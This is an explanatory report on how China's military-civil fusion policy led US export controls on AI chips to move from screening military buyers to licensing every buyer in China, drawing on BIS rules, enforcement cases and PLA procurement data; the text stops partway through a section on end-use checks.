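# Why military-civil fusion moved US chip export controls from screening buyers to restricting all of China

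## What are military-civil fusion and chip export controls?

Military-civil fusion, also called civil-military fusion, is China's state policy of sharing technology, people and resources between the civilian and military sectors. Export controls are rules that require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. Until 2022 the United States let most Chinese buyers have the most powerful AI chips and tried to block only buyers that served the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That year it began to require a licence for every buyer in China. Supporters of the change argued that military-civil fusion had made it hopeless to separate military buyers from civilian ones.

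### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A GPU performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through a smaller number in sequence. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides easily into pieces, so a GPU finishes it much sooner. The largest models need thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so each chip needs a very fast connection to its neighbours as well as raw speed. This connection sets data-centre chips apart, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a 2022 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The chips in games consoles also perform many calculations at once, but their makers optimise them to work in single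 machines.

The same chip can do civilian or military work. A company can use it to rank web pages, a university laboratory to model proteins, and an institute to simulate the flow of air over a missile. Its owner can switch it from one job to another by loading different software. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives smartphones as a civilian use of chips, and nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and missile defences as military ones. When the US government restricted the most advanced chips in 2022, its stated concerns included faster military planning and logistics, autonomous weapons, weapons-design calculations and the surveillance of citizens.

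CSIS cited an estimate by Fubon Securities, an investment firm, that the American chip designer Nvidia accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. US export controls could therefore affect nearly every Chinese organisation that wanted to build a large AI system, whatever its purpose.

### Military-civil fusion as Chinese policy

Chinese leaders wanted civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces well before Xi Jinping took power. The idea began to develop into a strategy for modernising the military in the 1990s, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University. At the time, officials called it "integration" (*jiehe*, literally "combining"). In CSIS's *China’s Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, Audrey Fritz traced the first authoritative use of "fusion" (*ronghe*) to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, who made it a guiding principle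 in his report to the Communist Party's congress in 2007. Fritz counted four uses of the term in the national five-year plan for 2011–2015 and ten in the next plan.

The policy's scope widened when its name changed from "integration" to "fusion". Integration had mostly concerned defence technology, but The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* lists logistics, human capital and mobilisation for war as parts of fusion, alongside weapons research. Official English translations often use "integration" for both Chinese words, so the same policy appears under several names.

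Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in March 2015, and the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, ratified the decision a year later. On 22 January 2017 he became chairman of a new central commission to run the strategy. According to The Diplomat's *China's Answer to the US Military-Industrial Complex* (2017), the commission aimed to cut costs and bring existing civilian technologies and services into the PLA. Provinces then set up their own commissions. Qiushi's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), the official English text of the charter adopted in October 2022, includes fusion among seven strategies that the Party "shall implement".

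At the commission's first full meeting, in June 2017, Xi called for an "integrated national strategic system and capability", according to the official English summary, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021). He told officials to remove barriers and lower entry thresholds so that more companies, skilled people, technology and capital could take part. He also wanted planners to design infrastructure in fields such as space, cyberspace and the oceans for both civilian and military use from the start.

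A government plan for science and technology from the same year is more concrete. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*. Its introduction defines fusion as a two-way exchange of technology and other resources through which the armed forces and civilian industry strengthen each other. Analysts call it spin-off when a defence laboratory's invention finds a commercial market, and spin-on, the direction that concerns American export officials, when a private company's invention is used in a weapon or a command post.

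Military-civil fusion relies mostly on ordinary tools of industrial policy. The planners described shared research equipment, joint research institutes and technology parks in places such as Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and they counted the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and the BeiDou satellite navigation system among fusion's successes. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, describes a laboratory for maritime fusion that a national marine science laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy founded in 2016. Its members have since fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines.

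China also opened up defence contracting and ownership. In a December 2017 circular, its cabinet, the State Council (2017), allowed private capital into defence companies outside special fields such as strategic weapons. It also promised to cut the number of permits firms need to produce weapons and told the military and civilian sectors to share laboratories and test facilities. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) describes a state-run investment fund that concentrates on firms with both civilian and military products.

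In its national AI plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), the State Council called for regular coordination among universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry. It also wanted AI to support military command, decision-making and defence equipment, and civilian researchers to take on major defence projects. Cities wrote their own versions. Tianjin's, which CSET summarised in *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, is among the most detailed. City officials described the PLA's technical priorities at length, aiming to blunt foreign export controls, but did not explain how they would pay for any of it.

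American politicians have described all this as compulsion. Vice President Mike Pence claimed in 2019 that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much the same claim a few months later. The Chinese policy documents of 2017 read differently. Xi talked of encouraging capable firms, and the State Council of allowing private investment; neither text puts a general duty on companies to hand over what they have. The distinction matters less for export controls than it may seem to. A military that can buy from a willing company, or work beside a willing university, does not need to coerce either. (How well the policy works is another matter, and the authors of the science plan themselves complained of weak incentives and blocked channels.)

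Beijing has since stopped advertising the policy, but it does not seem to have given it up. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and the outlines of the two most recent five-year plans omit it. Yet the plan of March 2026, in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, commits the government to coordinate military and civilian planning, share resources between the two sectors and improve how the armed forces adopt advanced civilian technology. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, treats that chapter as the plan's section on fusion, and reads its promise of "green channels" for civilian technology as a sign both of renewed effort and of obstacles that years of reform have not removed. The provincial commissions also still exist, and the Qingdao laboratory continues under a blander name.

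### How the United States controls exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page lists economic objectives and American technology leadership alongside national security as the bureau's goals. A licence is the bureau's permission to export, and BIS notes that relatively few dual-use exports need one.

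Under a licence requirement, a seller can still export if officials approve its application. Approval depends largely on the review policy. Officials may judge each application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review, or they may apply a presumption of denial and refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. A presumption of denial can stop a trade almost completely, so CSIS described the 2022 chip rule as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban.

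*Steps for Using the EAR*, BIS's guide to the Export Administration Regulations, helps exporters determine whether a shipment needs a licence. The steps cover what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A control can be based on any of these factors.

A control by item is based on a product's technical features. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List with ten categories, including electronics and computers. Each entry describes a type of product and gives the reasons for controlling it, such as national security or missile technology. Some descriptions are very exact. According to CSIS's summary, the 2022 threshold covered chips that could perform 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. For a few entries, sellers need a licence whatever the destination.

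Far more often, a control depends on the destination country. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes a chart with a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. An X where the two meet means that the seller needs a licence, unless an exception applies. In the bureau's example, an exporter wants to send an item to Chad. The item is controlled for two reasons, national security and anti-terrorism. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The customer's identity doesn't matter at this step. A country-wide limit on chips works the same way, applying to a type of item and a destination regardless of the buyer.

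A control by end use or end user instead depends on who the customer is or what the customer will do. It can apply to any item under the regulations, including ordinary goods that are not on the Control List. BIS may name particular organisations, or it may describe a class of buyer, such as those that serve a foreign military, and leave exporters to work out who belongs to it. The military end-use rule contains the detailed definitions. How well such a description works depends on what sellers and officials know about the customer.

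Suppose a PLA research institute, a university and an internet company in China each order the same data-centre chip from an American company. If BIS controls the chip by item alone, regardless of buyer or destination, the seller needs a licence for all three orders and would also need one to sell the chip to a hospital in France. It could still sell all three Chinese customers a chip just below the technical threshold without a licence.

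Under an end-user control, the seller needs a licence to supply the institute if the institute orders in its own name. The university is harder to screen because one laboratory may work on a navy contract while most departments have nothing to do with the armed forces. If neither the seller nor BIS knows about the contract, the chips ship without a licence. The internet company may have no military customers when it orders the chips but acquire one a year later, when the chips are already in its data centre.

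With a country-wide limit, the seller needs a licence for all three Chinese buyers, while the French hospital is free to buy. The requirement applies whether or not anyone finds out about the navy contract. The university's medical researchers and the internet company's search engineers therefore face the same barrier as the institute. If officials review applications case by case, they must ask about the navy contract after all, and the problem of telling buyers apart passes from the seller to them. Under a presumption of denial, they can skip most of that inquiry because they refuse nearly everyone.

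### The argument in three premises

In October 2022, CSIS summarized the case for restricting all of China: because of military-civil fusion, American controls could not effectively target China's military without also targeting its commercial industry. The argument has three premises.

1. **The Chinese military can draw on civilian buyers.** A chip that a university or an internet company imports lawfully may end up doing military work, whether through a joint project, a resale or rented computing time.
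2. **Officials cannot tell which buyers these are.** Civilian and military work go on inside the same organisations, and neither American officials nor American sellers can see enough of it to separate the safe customers from the others.
3. **Only a limit on all buyers works.** This needs more than the truth of the other two premises. It supposes that no affordable improvement in screening would do the job, and also that a country-wide limit does in fact keep chips out of the PLA's hands.

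## How did the military end-use and end-user rule work?

Before 2022, American officials had two main ways to keep otherwise unrestricted goods from the Chinese military. They could name an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. For everyone else, they relied on a general rule, section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations. Section 744.21 required a licence only if American export law applied to the goods, the goods were on the section's own list, the buyer or the use was military, and the exporter knew it.

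### The 2007 rule covered uses, not users

The first version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), applied only to China. It covered a small number of goods that otherwise needed no licence for China. BIS had proposed 47 entries from its Control List. After exporters objected, officials considered each entry's military usefulness, its availability from other suppliers (especially Chinese ones) and the size of American sales, and kept 31 full or partial entries. These covered about 20 kinds of product, such as aircraft engines, lasers, underwater systems and inertial navigation equipment. The electronics entries covered very fast oscilloscopes and flash X-ray machines but not chips in general. Computers above a set speed were also on the list, and a separate section, 744.17, already restricted some general-purpose microprocessors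 bound for military users. BIS expected exporters to need new licences for only about $5 million of goods a year.

The control depended on what the buyer would do with the item. A "military end use" meant building the item into a weapon or other military article, or using it to develop, produce, operate or maintain one. The buyer's identity did not matter in itself, so a Chinese aircraft maker could order a listed machine tool for its airliner workshop without a licence, even if it also built fighters at the same site.

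Exporters had asked for something simpler, a published list of military customers to avoid. BIS refused, saying that the control depended on how a buyer would use an item, not on who the buyer was. *BIS Announces the Elimination of License Exception CIV* (2020), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, gives another reason. The Bush administration deliberately left military end users out of the China rule because it was hard to determine whether a given Chinese company's work supported the military. If that account is right, fusion may have worsened the problem in the argument's second premise, that officials cannot tell which buyers serve the military, but did not create it, since officials had met the same problem eight years before Xi made fusion a national strategy.

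When an exporter applied for a licence, officials judged the case on its facts. They refused if the item would make a "material contribution" to China's military capabilities and so harm American security. The same rule also created a list of "validated end-users", which could receive specified goods without individual licences. A Chinese company could apply to join the list if it had a record of purely civilian work.

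### What an exporter had to know

In their 2006 comments on the draft rule, exporters told BIS that they often could not learn where their products ended up, especially when they sold through distributors. They wanted the rule to apply only when they had actual knowledge of a military use. BIS kept the broader definition of knowledge used elsewhere in its regulations, which includes being aware of a high probability that a fact is true as well as being sure of it. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that an exporter consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out more.

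A seller therefore could not protect itself by not asking questions. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software. In July 2025, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer Central South CAD Center was another name for the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university on the Entity List. Some sales to an associated company came after Cadence's own lawyers had spotted the warning signs. Cadence pleaded guilty, admitted to conduct that included 61 violations, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The case concerned the Entity List, not section 744.21, but both use the same definition of knowledge.

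The definition has no effect on a seller that checks a buyer, finds no sign of military work and ships. Section 744.21 does not require that seller to have a licence, so the sale is lawful even if the buyer has successfully hidden its military work.

BIS could supply the missing knowledge by sending an exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposed a licence requirement at once and without a published rule. Officials could do this if they saw an unacceptable risk that goods would reach the military. The letter could cover any item, including one not on the section's list. Officials could also give the notice orally if a signed letter followed within two working days. BIS used this power in August 2022, when it first restricted sales of AI chips to all of China. Before then, a letter helped only if officials already knew something about the customer that the exporter did not.

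### The expansion of April 2020

Thirteen years later BIS rewrote the section, this time citing fusion. In *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), BIS warned that exporters would have to examine Chinese customers more carefully because of the country's "widespread civil-military integration". The changes took effect on 29 June 2020.

The most important change extended the China rule to military end users, as BIS had already done for Russia and Venezuela in 2014. The definition covers the armed services, the national guard and police, and government intelligence bodies. It also covers any person or organisation "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, which can include a private company or a university. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a seller of listed goods to a military end user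 needs a licence even if the goods are for civilian work, and no minimum volume of military business exempts a company that does less. So the aircraft maker that could once buy a machine tool for its airliners without a licence now needed its supplier to get one.

BIS also widened "military end use". The old wording relied on a definition of "use" that required six activities together, from operation and installation to overhaul and refurbishing. After the change, an item only had to support or contribute to any one of them. Officials read "support" fairly narrowly, to mean direct help, such as providing test or inspection equipment.

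For chips, the change to the item list mattered more. BIS added 17 classification numbers, including 3A991, a residual entry for electronic devices and components not covered by the stricter entry 3A001. It includes many ordinary commercial chips. BIS also added 5A992, which covers lower-level encryption products, including a good deal of consumer and telecommunications equipment. Akin Gump judged that the list now reached virtually every part of the semiconductor industry. Most of these goods had not needed a licence for China before, so their sellers had little practice screening customers.

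Applications now faced a presumption of denial. BIS said an exporter could overcome it by documenting that a company with both civilian and military business would use the goods only for civilian purposes. On the same day, BIS abolished an exception that had let exporters send some goods controlled for national security reasons to civilian buyers in China without a licence. It also began requiring electronic filings for nearly every shipment of Control List goods to China, whatever the value, so officials could see what exporters were sending.

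Companies remained responsible for screening their customers. Another law firm's note, WilmerHale's *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020), observed that BIS's answers to common questions "effectively deputize companies" to identify risky customers. Many of the answers left the judgment to the exporter. BIS said that whether a military hospital is a military end user depends on its relation to the armed services and on which patients it treats. If one university department does civilian research while others work for the military, the seller should consider the other departments' military work along with everything else it knows about the civilian one. A parent company's military business is also relevant, but not decisive. When in doubt, exporters could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

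### How often exporters applied

According to the paperwork section of the 2020 rule, BIS had until then received only about two to three applications a year under the military end-use and end-user rule, for China, Russia and Venezuela combined. Officials believed that exporters did not apply because they expected a refusal.

Deterrence plausibly explains why exporters that knew they had a military customer rarely applied for licenses. But the number of applications would be just as low if exporters had not known, because they would have had no reason to apply. The short list of covered items in those years must also have kept the number down. The figure doesn't show how much was due to deterrence and how much to ignorance, but it does show that officials rarely got to examine a sale under this section before it happened.

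Licence applications rose quickly under the wider rule. BIS had predicted an increase, but one that would stay within its existing paperwork estimates. By late December 2020, less than six months after the rule took effect, exporters had filed several hundred applications. They had also sent more than 80 requests for guidance, including questions about whether 34 particular organisations were military end users. Officials were now seeing a substantial number of transactions, but only those that exporters had recognised as possibly military.

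### The Military End-User List

On 23 December 2020 BIS published a list of military end users, which it had declined to do in 2007. *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) named 102 organisations, 57 listed under China and 45 under Russia. Many of the Chinese entries were aerospace companies, including subsidiaries of the state aircraft and aero-engine groups. The list also included a bearing-testing centre in Hangzhou, the national satellite weather bureau and an oceanography institute.

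BIS published the names so that every exporter would learn them at the same time. Its earlier findings had been private. When officials told one exporter by letter that a customer was military, or refused the exporter a licence for that reason, its competitors did not find out and could keep selling to that customer. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

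A company that is not on the list can still be a military end user. All 102 organisations had met the definition before BIS named them, so listing them only informed exporters about buyers the rule already covered. BIS wrote that it could not list every military end user or foresee every military use, and that exporters still had to check customers it had not named. Some unlisted companies called for extra checks because they appeared on a separate public list drawn up under a 1998 defence law.

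BIS's list spared sellers from having to work out for themselves whether the 57 organisations named under China were military end users, but only when the named organisation took part openly in the sale as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user. If a listed institute stayed out of the paperwork and bought through an unlisted company, the seller again had to rely on its own inquiries.

### Chips made outside the United States

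Section 744.21 applies only to items "subject to" the American regulations, so even a seller that knew everything about its customer might not need a licence. These items include goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere in the world. Foreign-made products are covered only in certain cases, such as when they contain more than a set share of controlled American content (the de minimis rule) or fall under a foreign direct product rule, which extends the controls to specified goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Akin Gump advised foreign companies in 2020 to test their products against both rules.

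American companies designed most of the AI chips sold in China, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. An American design alone did not bring a foreign-made chip under the regulations, and in 2021 no foreign direct product rule covered sales to Chinese military end users as a group. Chips shipped directly from an Asian factory to a Chinese buyer therefore often fell outside section 744.21.

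BIS could extend its controls to foreign-made goods, as it did in 2020 with a foreign direct product rule aimed at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Miller & Chevalier report that the German company Bosch later paid about $36 million over sensors and automotive software from two German subsidiaries. The subsidiaries had relied on equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. The Huawei rule would not have applied if the same sensors had gone to an ordinary PLA laboratory.

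Companies also misjudged which products counted as American. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing of partly American-built machines to South Korea and then treated them as foreign goods. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. Finishing a product abroad did not necessarily make it foreign, whereas a chip fabricated in Taiwan from the start was foreign-made.

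Under a rule that took effect on 16 March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) required American people and companies to get a licence before supporting military-intelligence bodies in China, even if the goods involved were outside the regulations. The rule did not cover support for the rest of the PLA, and PLA purchase records from these years show military buyers benefiting from gaps in sellers' knowledge and in US jurisdiction.

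### A GPU sold to a distributor in 2021

Suppose that in mid-2021 an American company sells a data-centre GPU, made in Taiwan, to a distributor in Shenzhen, which then resells it to a PLA research institute. The legal result depends on the facts at each step.

1. The seller begins with jurisdiction. If the chip goes directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, has too little controlled American content to count and meets no foreign direct product rule, section 744.21 does not apply. The seller needs no licence under it, even if it knows about the institute. (If the institute belongs to military intelligence, the March 2021 rule requires one anyway.) If the chip passes through a warehouse in California, it is subject to the regulations and the analysis continues.

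2. The seller then checks the item list. Assume that the chip is classified under 3A991. That entry has been on the list since 29 June 2020, so the chip is covered. Before that date the seller could have stopped here, with no licence needed under this section.

3. Next comes the buyer. BIS does not treat a distributor as the end user, and having military customers does not turn it into a military end user. The institute is one, as part of the armed services, and it makes no difference whether it wants the chip for missile simulations or for its payroll.

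4. Everything now turns on what the seller knows. If the distributor has told it about the institute, the seller needs a licence. It also needs one if the delivery address is a military base and it chose not to ask why. If the distributor says that the chip is for general resale, and a reasonable check turns up nothing to the contrary, the sale is lawful without a licence.

5. A seller that does apply meets the presumption of denial. It would have to show that the institute's use was exclusively civilian, and very few sellers could show that about a PLA institute.

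6. The resale is a separate transaction. Because section 744.21 also covers transfers within China, the distributor needs a licence of its own to pass the chip on, and it can hardly claim not to know its customer.

In the last step the distributor breaks American law, but it does so in China, where American investigators have little power to detect the violation or act on it. The distributor knows where the chip is going, but the company that investigators can reach may not. Exporters raised the problem of distributors in 2006, and the 2020 expansion did not fix it. If the chip ships directly from Taiwan, even the distributor breaks no rule.

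### The 2024 proposal

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed restructuring the section. The proposal would have narrowed "military end user" to the armed forces, the national guard and groups that perform similar functions, such as mercenaries and paramilitaries. It would have moved companies and institutes that support military end uses into a new category, "military-support end user". The existing definition of "military end user" covers organisations whose functions are "intended to" support such uses. The new category would have covered any organisation whose functions do support them, regardless of intent. Actual support is easier to establish than intent when a company does both civilian and military work.

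The short item list would no longer have applied. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the armed forces anything subject to the regulations, and to send a military-support end user anything on the Commerce Control List. Officials would have reviewed both kinds of application for China with a presumption of denial. BIS also planned to move the names on the Military End-User List to the Entity List.

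The proposal would have narrowed the jurisdiction gap. Americans would have needed a licence to help a military end user buy foreign-made goods, so the American company in the example could not have knowingly supplied the institute from Taiwan without one. The restriction would not have covered a Taiwanese company selling the same chip, and it would have applied to military-support end users only if BIS had named them on the Entity List. The knowledge gap would have remained, because exporters would still have needed a licence for an unnamed customer only if they knew, or had reason to know, what it was.

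BIS has not adopted the 2024 proposal. The rule's December 2024 text, in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers more countries than before but still depends on the exporter's knowledge and on the item list. That list was still in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. The Commerce Department's 2026 agenda includes a rule on exports to military and intelligence end users and on Americans' support for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The department expects to issue it within a year. The description matches the 2024 proposal, but the department calls the rule "proposed", so BIS may be preparing a new proposal rather than a final rule. The entry had already appeared on an earlier agenda, according to the same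 firm's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

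## Why is it hard to tell which Chinese buyers serve the military?

The military end-use and end-user rule relied on sellers to recognise their military customers. Some were easy to identify, such as a missile institute inside a state arms group. A company that made survey drones and occasionally won an army contract was much harder to classify.

The best public evidence on who supplies the PLA is in its own contract notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers identified these notices using keywords and a language model, and a person decided where the two methods disagreed. "AI-related" included drones, data labelling, simulators and specialised chips as well as language models. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the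 researchers sorted the 338 that had won at least two contracts by what each organisation said about its own ownership.

The sample leaves out secret contracts and some notices from early 2023, so it does not represent all PLA purchasing. It also postdates the October 2022 decision, so it could not have informed that decision. PLA suppliers do not necessarily buy American chips. But a company that regularly does military work may well meet BIS's definition of a military end user, so these suppliers are roughly the customers an American seller would have needed to recognise.

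### State defence companies

Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state arms groups or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. State companies' contracts were also the largest on average, at $747,340, more than four times the average for private firms.

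Sellers can screen these groups fairly easily at the top, where the names are well known and the United States has listed many of the institutes. CETC's 54th Research Institute, for example, was already on the Entity List when it won seven AI contracts, one of them for a drone-control simulator. Lower down it gets harder. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and its products include power-plant equipment. McFaul and colleagues ran into this themselves. They first counted 439 organisations with two or more contracts, and got to 338 only by crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parents. Even then they had to rely on what companies disclosed, because Chinese ownership structures are so opaque. (Some military buyers have used ownership chains and shell companies deliberately.)

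Official lists also lagged behind public information. CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering describes itself as China's first research institute for automated command systems. The United States added it to the Entity List only in December 2022, two months after restricting AI chips for the whole country, and cited its work in developing and acquiring AI chips for the military. A careful seller could have identified this customer from its website, so the failure in a case like this had little to do with military-civil fusion.

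### Universities

Seven Chinese universities overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology have such close ties to the arms industry that analysts call them the Seven Sons of National Defence. They include Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven won AI contracts in the CSET sample, 114 in total, of which Northwestern Polytechnical won 33. A seller that knows the seven names can refuse to sell to those universities or apply for a licence.

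To assess other universities, many companies and research offices use the China Defence Universities Tracker, which rates the risk of working with more than 150 Chinese institutions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, launched it in 2019. McFaul and colleagues compared its ratings with the contracts. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it did not cover the other eight. A seller that refused only the universities rated high or very high would have accepted the remaining 22, or 43 per cent.

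Some of the 22 did work with an obvious military use. East China Normal University, which the tracker rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was missing from the tracker, won three, including one for prototype hardware that lets a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

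A single rating for a whole university can also overstate the risk of selling to some of its researchers. Tsinghua University, rated very high risk, won seven of the AI contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Refusing to sell to Tsinghua would keep chips from the people who wrote that software, but also from its medical researchers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences poses the same problem on a larger scale. It and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and 44 separate affiliates submitted bids. The United States has listed some of its institutes individually, such as the Shenyang Institute of Automation in June 2022.

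### Private firms that sell to everyone

Of the 338 repeat suppliers, 243 (72 per cent) were private companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues call them "nontraditional vendors" and warn that many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than the state companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and most are small.

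Chengdu JOUAV Automation makes drones and trades on the Shanghai stock exchange. It has customers in 40 countries, and it won 12 of the PLA contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. PIESAT, another listed company, sells satellite imaging and data software, and won a $572,622 contract for a system that analyses large datasets with AI. An American supplier that looked up either company would find a real commercial business. If it searched Chinese procurement notices, it would also find military work, but it would then have to decide how much military work is too much, because BIS set no minimum.

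Occasionally a private company supplies the PLA with a complete weapons system. Sichuan Tengden, founded by a former deputy chief engineer of a state fighter-design institute, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone called the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector making such a sale.

The PLA is looking for more commercial suppliers outside the defence industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Because requests come before contracts, the study covers what the PLA wanted and doesn't break down its suppliers. Most of the requests reviewed had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months for delivery, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA described even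 sensitive projects in surprising detail, which the paper attributes to its wanting to reach commercial vendors outside the defence industry. Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms.

Some companies may support the PLA without selling it anything. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and systems that run AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025, one unit sought a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military contractor can install one without becoming DeepSeek's customer. An American seller could investigate such a developer thoroughly, find no military contract, and still sell it chips that train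 a model the PLA later uses. Better information about buyers does not help here unless officials are willing to treat every leading AI developer as military.

Of the 338 repeat suppliers, 85 per cent came from outside the traditional defence sector. They were 243 private firms and 44 universities other than the Seven Sons. State companies, however, won about 63 per cent of the value of repeat suppliers' contracts with a published price, compared with 26 per cent for private firms and 11 per cent for research institutions.

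### How far fusion had gone

The main argument against treating all of Chinese industry as a military supplier predates these data. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 policy brief for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials had treated fusion as already achieved when it was still an ambition. On their account, Xi pushed fusion so hard because earlier reforms had stalled. State arms groups protected their monopolies, private firms struggled with licences and secrecy rules, and commercial work usually paid better. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010.

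Kania and Laskai also doubted that the government could make fusion work by giving orders. They accepted that the Party could force a company to surrender a particular technology, with or without a law. But companies often resisted even civilian regulators. When the internet regulator demanded user data, the ride-hailing company Didi handed over paper printouts, which were harder to use than digital files. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme.

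They wrote that many institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify, at least for now, because they often advertised the connection. They also thought American policy could give Chinese companies with global ambitions a reason to avoid military work. End-user controls provide such a reason, because a company that turns down PLA contracts can keep buying American goods. A country-wide limit with a presumption of denial removes that reason for the restricted chips, since the company gets none whether or not it works with the military.

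The contract data suggest that fusion is limited in scale. All the AI contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The average private contract was worth $170,048. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy had brought the private firms in, since China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway. But even if few firms take part, those that do can still be important. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy, which is compatible with her earlier view that the strategy was far from complete.

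The evidence is mixed on whether military suppliers are easy to identify. Three researchers compiled 1,560 names from public notices, whereas BIS's first Military End-User List had 57 Chinese entries. Most of the private firms and research institutions among the 338 suppliers the study examined more closely were not under American sanctions when it was published. BIS could have known much more than it did, which weakens the claim that fusion had made military buyers impossible to find. But a list built from award notices includes a company only after it has won a contract, and it omits secret contracts, which presumably matter most. Public sources can also disappear, and Probasco and colleagues report that the procurement requests they studied are no longer online.

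It is also hard to decide how much military work should put a supplier on a restricted list. Of the 1,560 contract winners, 1,222 won only one contract in two years. Listing them all would treat a firm with one small software job much like a missile institute, but leaving them off would exempt more than three-quarters of the known suppliers.

The CSET researchers favour different approaches in different fields. They warn against blanket restrictions on research partnerships and want detailed assessments of each institution. Bresnick, quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, complained that a "sledgehammer approach" was gaining momentum because it is easy. But he and McFaul argue for limiting China's access to chips as a whole, largely because the PLA uses models that civilian companies train.

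### Checking buyers in person

When documents do not show what a buyer does, American officials can check in person. BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. Before goods ship, officials can make a pre-licence check to establish whether the buyer is genuine. Afterwards, they can make a post-shipment verification to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised.

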